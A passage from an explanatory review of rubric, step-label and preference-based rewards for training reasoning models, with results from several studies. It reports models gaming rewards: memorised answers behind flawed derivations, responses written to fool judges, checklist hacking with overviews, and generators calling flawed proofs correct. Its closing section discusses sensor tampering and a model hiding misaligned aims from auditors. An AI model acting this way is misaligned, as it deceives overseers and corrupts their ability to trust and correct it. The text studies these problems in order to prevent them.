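The researchers suspected that the model had memorised such answers. To test this, they made it answer without reasoning and checked whether the right answer was among its 64 most likely answers. It was for 83% of the problems that had produced miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with other types of flaw. Allowing 64 guesses makes the test lenient, and the difference is only a correlation, but memorisation would explain how a failed derivation can end in the right number.

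Gemini-2.5-Pro then wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem, with criteria aimed at the six types of flaw. The instructions ruled out criteria that suit only one solution method. Gemini also scored a varied set of traces against the rubrics, and a 4-billion-parameter reward model learned to reproduce these scores.

This reward model found flawed traces with an F1 score of 0.69. A model that received only a description of the six types scored 0.55, and an existing PRM scored 0.38. The comparison slightly favours the rubric model and the PRM, because the researchers chose the best-performing cut-off for each. Of the traces that the rubric model gave full marks, 17.6% were still flawed.

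Even so, the reward changed what the policy learned. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on final answers and another on rubric scores, using the same 9,000 or so problems. They then counted the flaws in traces with right answers:

| Type of flaw | After training on answers | After training on rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Ignored conditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero | 232 | 113 |
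| Unproved assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that don't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

The last row went up, probably because the model now wrote more steps and had more chances to slip. This seems a good trade, because a reader can more easily find and correct a slip in an otherwise complete argument than fill in a missing derivation.

On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems that the model solved with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The share it answered correctly at least once, regardless of the reasoning, rose from about 58% to about 84%, so the gap between the two measures shrank from about 31 points to about 21. The exam has only 30 problems, and few users will sample 1,024 solutions and check them all.

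People contributed the list of flaws here, but Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and judged the reasoning in the test. The researchers compared its verdicts with human ones and found good agreement (an F1 score of 0.90) and no bias towards the rubric-trained model. They did not train a policy on scores Gemini gave without rubrics, which would have taken about 200 calls to Gemini per problem instead of one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning from a much stronger model rather than from the rubrics.

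### Experts grading proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) relied more on human judgement. To train a model to write proofs, DeepSeek used the same three-level rubric for every problem. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a proof with sound logic but minor errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a severe gap scores 0.

The team collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A second model, the verifier, then learned by reinforcement learning to write an analysis of a proof and predict the expert's score. If the expert's score is s and the verifier predicts s′, its reward is

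1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that the output is in the right format. Predicting 0.5 for a proof that the expert scored 0 therefore earns 0.5.

This reward depends only on the score, so the trace B problem recurs in the verifier, which could correctly give a proof 0 while objecting to a fault that isn't there. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses too, and trained a "meta-verifier" to predict those grades. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so that inventing faults lowered the reward. The average quality of the analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate. Because the verifier was trained to score well with the meta-verifier, a fresh set of expert grades would be more convincing evidence of the improvement.

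The model that writes the proofs, the generator, has to assess its own work as well. Without special training, it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Its reward is

0.76 · (proof's score) + 0.24 · (accuracy of its own score) · (quality of its own analysis),

where the accuracy is 1 − |s′ − s| again. If its analysis gets full marks, the rewards come out like this:

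| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a flaw always pays better than hiding it, and fixing it pays better still.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts took longer to find them, so the team gradually automated the grading. For each new proof, the verifier wrote many separate analyses and the meta-verifier checked every fault they reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed none of the faults, the proof got 1. The team threw out the unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human graders completely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

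Mathematicians graded the model's solutions to recent competition problems. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. These scores took a lot of computation. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

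The results show that a process starting with expert grades can produce excellent proofs, but without a comparison to the same model trained another way, we can't tell how much the grades contributed.

The success of DeepSeek's generic rubric seems to contradict Gunjal and colleagues' finding that generic criteria work badly. The results probably differ because the judge in Gunjal's study had only the rubric's wording to go on, while DeepSeek's verifier had learned from experts' grades what counts as a fatal error. Scoring needs expertise in the criteria or in the judge.

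### Missing criteria and narrow ones

The simplest way for a rubric to fail is to leave something out, as when trace B scores 1.0 without the third criterion. Longer rubrics help somewhat. In one test by Gunjal and colleagues, a model trained only on essential criteria scored 34.9% on HealthBench, while one trained on the full rubrics scored 37.2%.

Criteria for common mistakes made no difference, with 37.2% either way. The researchers suggest that it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes another model will make. Confusing wording may be another reason. The researchers say they phrased these criteria positively, so that meeting one earns credit, but their bicarbonate rubric includes "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". A judge could easily decide that a response with no warning meets this criterion. It is probably better to write such criteria after looking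 at the policy's actual mistakes, as the miracle-steps researchers did.

A criterion can also be too narrow. Suppose a fourth trace multiplies 16 by 200 to get 3,200 and then divides by 64 to get 50. This method is valid, but the trace never contains 16/64 or reduces a fraction, so our rubric gives it only 0.5, less than the 0.7 Trace B gets for an invalid method. Rubrics extracted from a single expert's solution are especially likely to have this problem, because the expert's method can look like a requirement.

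Replacing the second and third criteria with "every operation is valid" would correct the scores. But this wording gives the judge less guidance, so a weak judge may not notice that cancelling digits is invalid. The best rubric for a weak judge is therefore more specific than the best rubric for a strong one.

### When the judge is wrong

Gunjal and colleagues tested judge models of several sizes on about 3,000 pairs, each containing a good medical answer and a deliberately worsened version. With rubrics, every judge picked the better answer more often, and small judges improved most.

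Like a PRM, however, a judge that is usually right can still be a poor reward. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, studied this problem at Huawei with questions about images. Their main remedy is to have a program decide as many criteria as possible:

1. For a criterion such as "answers 50", a language model, called the extractor, reads the trace and copies out its final answer.
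2. A program compares this value with the correct one.
3. For a criterion that no program can check, a judge model gives 0, 0.5 or 1.

The extractor never receives the correct value. If it received a correct value of 50, it might report 50 for a trace that mentions several numbers but gives no final answer. Neither the extractor nor the judge receives the image, because a model that can answer the question itself may credit the response with an answer the response doesn't contain.

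Programs can sometimes check more than the final answer. For the third tile criterion, an extractor could report the divisor used in the trace, and a program could test whether it goes into both 16 and 64, so 16 would pass and 6 would fail. The extractor needs to report a value rather than an opinion. If it reports "true" for "the reduction is valid", the program is only checking the word "true" and the language model is still making the judgement.

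Yu and colleagues also trained the model that extracts and judges. Its accuracy on individual criteria rose from 71.7% to 95.0%, measured against the combined verdicts of several stronger models. It judged every criterion correctly for 87.3% of responses.

They then tested it on 1,000 responses designed to be bad. The table shows how often it gave credit that the response didn't deserve:

| Type of bad response | Full method | Without program checks | With correct values visible |
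|---|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| Written to fool the judge | 18.0% | 21.2% | 22.4% |

All three versions were about 95% accurate on normal responses, so testing only on those would have given a developer no reason to prefer the full method. The safeguards reduced undeserved credit by about a fifth to a quarter in most rows. This is useful but leaves many errors to exploit, since the judge still gave undeserved credit in nearly one in five verdicts on responses written to fool it.

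### Responses written to please the judge

A longer response can earn undeserved credit from a rubric because it has more chances to mention something on the list. The rubric-trained model in the miracle-steps study wrote longer traces, but the longer ones were slightly less likely to be sound (a correlation of −0.24). The researchers take this as evidence that the model wasn't being rewarded merely for length, but it may only mean that harder problems need longer solutions and also produce more mistakes.

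A better test is to measure something that the training judge didn't influence. Bansal and colleagues did this in two ways. First, they counted how often the top three search results included a passage with the answer. They used a public collection of general-knowledge questions, not questions about finance:

| Query | Answer in the top three results |
|---|---|
| User's question, unchanged | 71.9% |
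| Rewriter trained on whether the search succeeded | 68.0% |
| Rewriter trained on a graded search score | 71.9% |
| Rewriter trained on the search score and the rubric | 73.6–74.0% |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 6% is the gap between the second row and the last. The gain over leaving the question unchanged is about 2 points. This smaller figure is more useful because the rewriter trained on search success did worse than no rewriter at all.

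Second, two judges that were not used in training and saw no rubric rated the answers that another model wrote from the search results. Both preferred the answers obtained with the rubric-trained rewriter, though only by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect seems real, and it came from about 100 graded examples.

Human graders are still the best check. Shao and colleagues used their own verifier to compare models on easier problems, but had mathematicians grade the competition results.

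### When every response gets the same score

On hard problems, all the attempts in a GRPO group often get the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from them. If a policy solves a problem 10% of the time, eight attempts will all fail 43% of the time. A rubric can still score a failed attempt that set up the right fraction higher than one that didn't.

Bansal and colleagues measured how often rewards differed within a group before training. When the reward depended only on whether the search succeeded, rewards differed in only 6.5% of groups. A graded search score raised this to 41.4%, and adding the rubric raised it to about 44%. The rubric therefore added little variation, but it helped by favouring better rewrites, since the graded score alone did no better than leaving the question unchanged.

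The opposite problem appears as the policy improves. Once every trace contains 16/64, that criterion adds the same 0.2 to every reward and has no effect on the update. If every trace meets every criterion, training stops, even if the traces still contain faults that no criterion covers.

Yu and colleagues deal with this partly by choosing harder problems. They had the untrained model attempt each problem eight times and kept only problems where at least one attempt got no credit on an essential criterion. This cut one of their datasets from 38,870 problems to 9,551.

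The method also stretches scores that are bunched together. Suppose three responses score 0.92, 0.95 and 0.99 on how accurately they copy some text. Spreading these between 0.5 and 1 gives 0.5, 0.71 and 1. If all the scores were below a passing threshold, they would be spread between 0 and 0.5 instead, so a group of failures can't produce a full mark. Stretching can't help when the scores are identical, as they will be for a yes-or-no criterion that every response meets.

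At that point the developer needs new criteria or a better judge. DeepSeek retrained its verifier in every round. The reward model in the miracle-steps study stayed fixed, and the researchers warn that a fixed model may undervalue valid kinds of reasoning it hasn't seen.

### When small virtues outweigh a fatal error

In the tile example, trace B gets 0.7 despite its invalid step. If the policy writes all three traces, their average reward is 0.63, so GRPO makes trace B slightly more likely, including the step that cancels the 6s, even though the rubric caught that error.

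Raising the weight of the third criterion would help in this group, but in a weighted sum, enough minor strengths can always make up for a serious fault. A medical response that recommends a dangerous dose could regain the lost points by being clear, polite and thorough.

Yu and colleagues instead label each criterion as essential or additional, and set the whole reward to 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5. If answering 50 and reducing by a common factor are both essential, trace A gets 1.0 and the other two get 0. The average is now 0.33, so GRPO makes trace B less likely.

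A drawback of the gate is that traces B and C now get the same reward, although B is closer to a sound solution. If every attempt fails an essential criterion, all the rewards are 0 and the policy learns nothing, which is the problem rubrics were supposed to solve, so it makes sense to keep the list of essential criteria short.

A second rule sets the reward to 0 if two or more essential criteria get only partial credit. In the paper's formulas, this rule applies after the stretching, so a response that scores 0.95 on two essential criteria could get a reward of 0 because another response in its group scored 0.99 on both. This seems too harsh, and a developer who borrows the method might prefer to apply the rule to the original scores.

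The whole method still did better than rewarding right answers. Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on three datasets and tested it on 15 benchmarks. Its average score was 73.5 before training, 76.4 to 77.4 after training on answers, and 77.7 to 78.2 after training on rubrics. For both methods, they reported the saved version with the best benchmark average, so all the trained scores are probably slightly too high.

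Careful weighting may matter less than these examples suggest when the criteria are good. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the HealthBench score rose slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. Their judge gave an overall rating, though, and even without labels could presumably weigh a dangerous dose more heavily than an awkward sentence, which a program that adds up points can't do.

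## What each signal keeps and loses, and how one can be turned into another

An annotator who reads trace B carefully may notice much more than a preference pair, a step label or a rubric can record. Suppose she thinks aloud as she checks it:

"Sixteen out of sixty-four, fine. Should that be out of two hundred? No, that comes later. Cancel the 6s... is that allowed? Try it on 12/24. That would give a quarter, but it's a half, so no. They were lucky. I'd have divided by 16, since it obviously goes into both."

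The table shows how much of this each signal keeps:

| Signal | What she supplies | Unit judged | What survives | What disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pair | "A is better than B" | Two whole traces | The order of quality | The place of the mistake and the reason |
| First-error label | "The second line is wrong" | One line at a time | The place of the mistake | The reason, and everything after the second line |
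| Rubric | "Yes" to two criteria, "no" to "reduces by a common factor" | The whole trace, once per criterion | The reason, and an order of quality from the total | The place of the mistake, and any fault without a criterion |

All three signals lose her doubt, her false start about the 200 tiles, her test on 12/24 and her reason for choosing to divide. Her doubt would be easy to keep, because the loss function for step labels also accepts fractions, such as 0.2 from someone who is fairly sure that a line is wrong. Even the transcript doesn't show how she saw that 16 goes into 64, since people can report little about well-practised steps.

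The test on 12/24 may be the most useful thing lost, because a model could apply it to other shortcuts. A developer could keep it by training a PRM to write critiques. Zheng and colleagues give a training loss for this with two terms, one for predicting a reference critique, which a person may have written, and one for predicting the step label.

### How much information a label can hold

A label with N possible values carries at most log2 N bits. It reaches this limit only if all the values are equally likely and the annotator never makes a mistake.

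| Signal | Possible labels | Upper bound | For the tile problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pair without ties | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| First-error label on n steps | n + 1 | log2(n + 1) bits | 2 bits |
| k yes-or-no criteria | 2^k | k bits | 3 bits |

The extra 1 in n + 1 is for a trace with no mistake. PRM800K has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 traces, or about 11 per trace, so the position of the first mistake carries at most log2 12 ≈ 3.6 bits. Marking all 11 steps independently would raise the limit to 11 bits, but *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* notes that labels after the first mistake can be ambiguous.

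Pairs look even less efficient if you count reading time, because the annotator reads two traces to supply one bit. Ranking several traces is more efficient. There are 24 ways to order four traces, so a full ranking carries up to 4.6 bits, or a little over 1 bit per trace.

Mistakes by annotators lower all these figures. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If each was right with probability p and they erred independently, they would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which makes p about 0.84. When the two options are equally likely, a label with this accuracy carries

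1 + p log2 p + (1 − p) log2(1 − p) bits,

or a little over a third of a bit.

Rubrics lose information when criteria overlap or when nearly every trace meets them. A criterion that 95% of traces meet carries only 0.29 bits. If the policy writes traces A, B and C equally often, the three yes-or-no verdicts of the tile rubric together carry 1.6 bits instead of the maximum of 3, partly because all three traces contain 16/64.

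The k-bit limit applies only to the verdicts. The wording of each criterion also carries information about the problem. An expert needs to write a criterion only once, and a judge model can then apply it to any number of traces.

### Why more bits may not help

PRM800K labels neutral steps separately, which raises the maximum information that labels for 11 steps can carry from 3.6 bits to nearly 12. But whether neutral steps were counted as correct or incorrect made little difference to the PRM's results. Similarly, a list of ten formatting criteria can carry up to ten bits, but none of those criteria would stop a model from cancelling digits.

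The most valuable information in a signal is what a signal that is easier to collect misses. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, examined the steps of about 1,000 solutions by an 8-billion-parameter model. Of the 388 solutions with right answers, exactly half had at least one wrong step. For those 388 solutions, knowing whether every step is sound therefore provides one full bit of information that checking the answer does not.

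Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, tested whether it matters where the labels place the mistake. They trained PRMs on sets of 40,000 traces with step labels. In one set, a search located the first mistake in each wrong-answer trace. In another, they placed the mistake at random. The PRM trained on random places was poor at finding mistakes, even though its labels had the same form. The paper's labels treat every step of a right-answer trace as correct, so they would miss the error in trace B.

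### Reading step rewards out of a DPO model

Converting one signal into another can't recover what the annotator thought but didn't record. A developer who has only preference pairs and wants step rewards must get the missing detail from a model or from more traces. DPO offers a way to try this conversion with little compute.

The DPO derivation expressed the reward for a whole trace as β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], plus a term that depends only on the problem. The probability of a trace is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

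r(x, y) = Σ β log [π(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})].

Adding up the terms for the tokens in one line gives an implicit step reward. Here are some invented probabilities for trace B, with β at 0.1:

| Line | Reference model | Trained model | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The blue share is 16/64" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "Cancel the 6s to get 1/4" | 0.30 | 0.03 | −0.23 |
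| "So 50 tiles" | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.01 |

The second line gets nearly all the blame, although no annotator marked it.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, explain what these numbers mean. Let q_t be the sum of the step rewards up to step t. Then

q_t = β log E[exp(r(x, y) / β)],

where the average is over the ways in which the reference model might finish the trace from that point. To see why, note that exp(r / β) is the ratio π / π_ref for the whole trace. The part of the ratio before the cut is fixed. The part after it averages to 1, because weighting π / π_ref by π_ref leaves the probabilities under π, which add up to 1.

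The reward for a step, q_t − q_{t−1}, therefore measures progress. When β is very large, q_t is the average reward of the continuations, like a soft Monte Carlo label, and when β is very small, it is the highest reward among them, like a hard label. Yuan and colleagues argue that a value in between could be more accurate than either.

They describe the log-ratio form of the reward as their only assumption, but the step rewards are useful only if the whole-trace rewards are also accurate for continuations that never appeared in training. The formula holds for any two language models that give some probability to the same traces, even if neither was trained to judge reasoning. It guarantees that the step rewards are consistent with the whole-trace rewards, which may themselves be wrong.

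Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive a related result for single tokens. If the policy is the best one for some reward, its log-ratio satisfies

β log [π*(token) / π_ref(token)] = r(token) + V(after) − V(before),

where V is the value of the best policy's future, including the cost of departing from the reference model. The log-ratio therefore mixes the reward for a token with the change in what is likely to follow.

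Preferences can't separate these two parts. Suppose one annotator takes off a point as soon as she reads "Cancel the 6s", and another takes it off at the end for the same reason. Both annotators give every trace the same total, so they make the same choices and produce the same log-ratios.

The score also depends on how the developer made the pairs. If the chosen trace always has a right answer and the rejected one a wrong answer, cancelling the 6s scores about as high as dividing by 16. The −0.23 in the table is possible only if the data includes pairs where a sound trace is chosen over an unsound one with the same answer.

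### How well implicit step rewards work

The evidence in *From r to Q* is one worked example, with a few more in an appendix. The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. They then edited a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The token rewards singled out both errors and changed little elsewhere. This is encouraging, but a false salary is much easier to spot than an invalid step in a proof.

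Yuan and colleagues ran a larger test. They took 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, labelled the solutions only as right or wrong, and trained log-ratio reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also made Monte Carlo step labels for the same solutions, using the Math-Shepherd method. Each reward model then chose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions to MATH problems by three other models. The table gives the average share of correct choices:

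| Reward model | Training labels | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's own probabilities | None | 45.8% |
| Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo step labels | 47.8% |
| Log-ratio, cross-entropy loss | Right or wrong | 48.4% |
| Log-ratio, DPO loss | Right-over-wrong pairs | 50.4% |

The DPO version beat step labels made from the same solutions. Math-Shepherd also needed about 39 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version. But choosing the most plausible solution according to Llama scored 45.8%, so training on pairs added less than 5 points. A fourth version, trained with the KTO loss, scored 45.7%, even though the paper's introduction says all the variants beat Math-Shepherd.

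Further training on the Math-Shepherd step labels didn't help the DPO version, whose average went from 50.4% to 50.1%. (The paper gives averages of 49.3% and 49.2%, but these don't match the nine results it lists for each model.) Yuan and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean step labels are useless, because theirs were noisy and another training method might have made better use of them.

A model that scores solutions well may still solve problems poorly. Llama solved 45.2% of the MATH problems before training and 25.8% after becoming the best scorer in the table. A developer who wants implicit rewards should therefore use separate models for scoring and solving problems.

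Picking right answers is also easier than finding mistakes. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of a 0.6-billion-parameter model on ProcessBench. A DPO reward model scored 27.8, and one trained on right-or-wrong labels, as in Yuan and colleagues' cross-entropy version, scored 25.4. Gao and colleagues blame the training loss, which depends only on the total for the trace. If trace B needs a total of −0.24, training could put all of it on the cancelled 6s or on a turn of phrase common in rejected traces, and either would fit the pair equally well.

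Their remedy trains the score at every token to predict whether the trace will reach the right answer. This raised the ProcessBench score to 39.1, but accuracy at picking answers rose only from 25.1% to 28.1%. The method still labels every point in trace B a success. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their labels record whether a continuation worked, not whether the earlier steps were correct.

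Wording can have too much influence as well. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives a formula in which the effect of one training trace on the reward of another depends on the exact tokens in each. Training a model to reward "divide both numbers by 16" may therefore do little to raise its reward for "both are multiples of 16, so simplify". Gao and colleagues cite evidence that reward models with a separate scoring layer can work better on unfamiliar text.

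Adding up the step rewards introduces a bias towards length. *LaSeR* (2025) tracked the running total for 32 traces that a reasoning model wrote for one competition problem, and the longer traces tended to finish with higher totals. This is bad for ranking, because wrong solutions are generally longer. The bias is expected when a trained model scores its own traces, because the average log-ratio of the tokens it samples is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so extra tokens tend to raise the total. For traces by the reference model, the average is never positive, so extra tokens tend to lower the total. Yuan and colleagues instead scored each trace by its lowest step reward.

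PRIME, the reinforcement learning method that updates its reward model during training, gets its step rewards this way. According to *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, PRIME uses each token's log-ratio to decide how much to raise or lower that token's probability. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* adds that PRIME combines these rewards with the outcome reward.

### From rubrics to pairs

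Rubric scores are easy to turn into preference pairs. Traces A, B and C scored 1.0, 0.7 and 0.2 on the tile rubric, which gives three pairs: A over B, A over C and B over C. The pairs keep the order but lose the reasons for the scores and the sizes of the gaps between them. Training on B over C with DPO also makes the model more likely to cancel the 6s, as B does, because DPO raises the probability of the whole chosen trace.

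A developer can use the sizes of the gaps to decide which pairs to keep, because one bit from a well-chosen pair can be more useful than several bits from pairs chosen at random. Lee and colleagues selected 5,000 pairs this way, and they worked about as well as all 16,500. Even the top 1,000 pairs raised the score on hard mathematics problems by up to 2.3 points over the untrained model.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) makes DPO pairs using a separate list of requirements for each instruction. A language model wrote the lists either from the instruction alone or from the instruction and some candidate responses. Lists written from the instruction alone read more naturally, but GPT-4o rated those written with candidate responses higher for objectivity and overall quality, probably because real responses show which faults are worth checking for.

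Chen and colleagues cite this work as evidence that checklists consistently outperform reward models that give a single score. But the work is about following instructions, and a checklist that works for "write three short paragraphs" may not work for a long proof. Early on, models also hacked the reward by sometimes writing an overview of the response instead of the response itself, presumably because an overview can touch on every requirement.

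### From pairs to rubrics

A language model can also turn a preference pair into a rubric by inferring criteria that explain the choice. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used this method in *OpenRubrics* to produce both explicit rules and more general principles. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that they then trained one model to write rubrics and another to judge by them, using only examples consistent with the original preferences. Liu and colleagues report that their reward model beat others of similar size by 8.4% on tests of reward models.

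*CDRRM* (2026) describes a similar filter in more detail. A model judges the pair again using only the new rubric, and the rubric stays in the dataset if the verdict matches the original choice.

This filter is weak for a single pair. If an annotator preferred A to B, a model might infer the criterion "reduces by a valid operation", "names the divisor" or "sounds formal". All three could reproduce the choice, but only one is the annotator's reason. A rubric that picked winners at random would also pass half the time. Testing each rubric on ten other pairs of the same kind would be much stricter, since a random rubric would pass all ten only about once in a thousand tries.

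Inferred rubrics also inherit the annotators' biases. If people preferred longer traces, a rubric that explains their choices well will reward length. But a developer can read the rubric and delete that criterion, which is much harder to do with a preference hidden in a model's parameters.

### From rubrics to steps

A rubric can replace the answer check in Monte Carlo labelling. The developer might have a model write 32 continuations from a step, grade each complete trace against the rubric and average the grades. A step's value is the change in this average from the previous step.

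Unlike an answer check, this method can catch the error in trace B. Suppose that after the first line the policy divides by 16 in 40% of traces, cancels the 6s in 40%, writes 1/3 in 20%, and never corrects itself. The average grade at that point is 0.72, and the chance of a right answer is 0.80.

| Second line | Change in average grade | Change in chance of right answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Divide both numbers by 16 to get 1/4" | +0.28 | +0.20 |
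| "Cancel the 6s to get 1/4" | −0.02 | +0.20 |
| "16/64 is 1/3" | −0.52 | −0.80 |

The rubric must cover the part of the trace before the cut to penalize the cancelled 6s. The averages are also noisy. With 32 continuations, the average of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.05, so a change of −0.02 is indistinguishable from zero, but the gap between dividing and cancelling is still clear.

Converting the averages into yes-or-no labels with a cut-off of 0.5 would lose that gap again, because both 1.0 and 0.7 would become a "yes". The method also requires a lot of generation and grading, since a ten-step trace needs 320 continuations and a rubric grade for each one. There is little published evidence on how PRMs trained this way compare with others.

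Xie and colleagues' step-wise rubrics take less compute because they need no continuations. A judge model marks whether each criterion applies and which step it concerns. For trace B, it would attach "reduces by a common factor" to the second line and "answers 50" to the last.

The reward works like this:

1. Good practices and unusual insights earn credit, while known pitfalls incur a penalty. Each type has a fixed budget, so a longer list doesn't give a larger total.
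2. The training program adds up the credits and penalties for each step and compares the result with the same-numbered step in other traces for the problem.
3. It applies the result only to that step's tokens, on top of the usual reward for a right answer.

GPT-5 wrote the criteria by comparing its own right and wrong attempts at about 16,000 problems. This turned answer checks into rubrics, which then became step rewards.

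Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was higher than with one rubric score for the whole trace, by 3.57 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 2.75 points for a 32-billion-parameter model. On the 2025 AIME, the share of the smaller model's attempts with a right answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%. The share that got stuck rewriting and rechecking earlier steps fell from 48.1% to 26.5%.

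This is good evidence that it's worth keeping a record of where a fault occurs. But the method also separates the rubric reward from the answer reward, which may account for some of the gain. Comparing steps by number is also crude, because if one trace restates the problem first, its division becomes the third step, and the program compares it with other traces' final answers.

### Direct comparisons

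Experiments have compared two signals at a time, and which does better depends on the test. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, preference pairs beat Monte Carlo step labels at picking right answers. Gan and colleagues concluded that step annotations are still particularly important for finding mistakes, after a PRM trained on pseudo-labels did very badly on ProcessBench. Xie and colleagues compared two ways of using rubrics, but did not compare rubrics with human step labels.

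No published experiment seems to compare pairs, step labels and rubrics on the same traces with the same annotation budget. The budget would have to be in hours, because the signals take different amounts of work. Suppose reading a trace carefully takes five minutes and writing a rubric takes half an hour. In 100 hours, annotators could judge 600 pairs, mark the first mistake in 1,200 traces or write rubrics for 200 problems. For traces of PRM800K's typical length, the step labels would carry up to about 4,300 bits and the pairs at most 600. The rubrics would also need a judge model, whose quality would affect the result.

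Such an experiment would need to measure whether the steps are sound as well as whether the answers are correct, and include many traces like B. Otherwise it would favour pairs and step labels made from answer checks, which cost far less than human judgements.

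## Whether rewarding written reasoning makes it safer or less informative

Some researchers want to supervise reasoning because they think it makes AI safer as well as more accurate. If people have approved every step towards a plan, the plan is less likely to contain something they would object to. But a model rewarded for steps people like may learn to write such steps even when they have little to do with how it reaches its answers.

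### The case for approving each step

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), of Ought, the research lab that developed the AI research assistant Elicit, argue for process supervision in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They place machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers train the whole system on its results. At the other, they divide the task into parts that a person can understand, and supervise each part directly. People already trust some things because they understand the parts. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed.

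Rewarding written reasoning makes it possible to train AI on many important tasks that have no results to reward. A reader can judge today whether a 30-year forecast is based on sound studies, without waiting to see if it comes true. Rewarding reasoning is also safer. Any measure of results only approximates what people want, so a capable system may find a way to raise its score in ways nobody approved, such as by tampering with the sensors that report the results. Rewarding only steps that people understand and endorse leaves less room for this.

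By this standard, many of the step rewards in earlier sections don't count as process supervision. Monte Carlo labels and progress rewards depend on the final answer, so they would reward tampering with a sensor if the tampering reliably worked. Human labels for the validity of each step do count, but a PRM trained on them only imitates the annotators' approval, and policies have learned to exploit cases where the two differ.

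Safer methods often reduce performance, and this loss is called an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues claimed that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", because their PRM picked right answers more often than their ORM did. They warned that this might not hold outside mathematics, and later PRMs trained on mathematics have indeed done much worse in science and logic. Their experiment only used the reward models to select among finished traces, so it didn't test whether a policy trained on approved steps would be safer.

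Stuhlmüller and Byun saw that developers would be tempted to train on outcomes instead. Training all of a system's parts on a single metric can nearly always improve its score on that metric, but the parts then no longer have clear roles. In 2022, they thought either approach could still win. For reasoning models, training on final answers is ahead so far.

They also proposed going further than step labels by limiting how much computation happens out of sight. With step labels alone, a language model that writes ten approved lines is still one large network, and approving the lines doesn't reveal what the network computed to write them.

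### What approval may cost

This gap is the starting point for Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*. He points out that each approved step is itself the outcome of a process nobody has seen. His target is a version of the idea from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, which works like this:

1. The model thinks for a limited time with no access to the outside world.
2. It proposes a step, such as sending an email.
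3. People audit a small fraction of the proposals, grading how reasonable each looks before anyone carries it out.
4. The grade affects only the thinking behind that proposal, not any earlier steps.

The training signal never includes a step's real consequences, so training can't gradually reinforce small deceptions that happen to succeed. Byrnes agrees that the scheme solves this problem. The fourth rule is stricter than most reinforcement learning with step scores. Cheng and colleagues' method, for example, gives the correct first line of trace B the same low return as the cancelled 6s.

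His main objection is the loss of capability. Suppose a model designing an airplane proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This might be the right question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the project can't distinguish it from many others that sound just as reasonable. Because the model is rewarded for the audit's result and not the project's, the audit has to be good enough to pick out the useful proposal, which could mean redoing much of the work.

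Steps that gather information are especially hard to audit. If a model's stated reason for a request to buy a $225 laser safety standard is that it is unsure of the rules, the auditor can't tell whether it really is unsure. Auditors would also have trouble approving good ideas that no person understands. Byrnes suspects that an advanced system trained this way might not be able to do anything significant.

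He also doubts that approval would give a model the right aims. The model in the first step gets better grades if it plans well and predicts what the auditor will think. Auditors care about what happens later, so a model with its own preferences about the future could do well in training as long as those preferences led to proposals that auditors liked. Its grades wouldn't distinguish it from a model with the right aims until it met a situation where its preferences conflicted with the auditors', and by then it might be too late to correct it.

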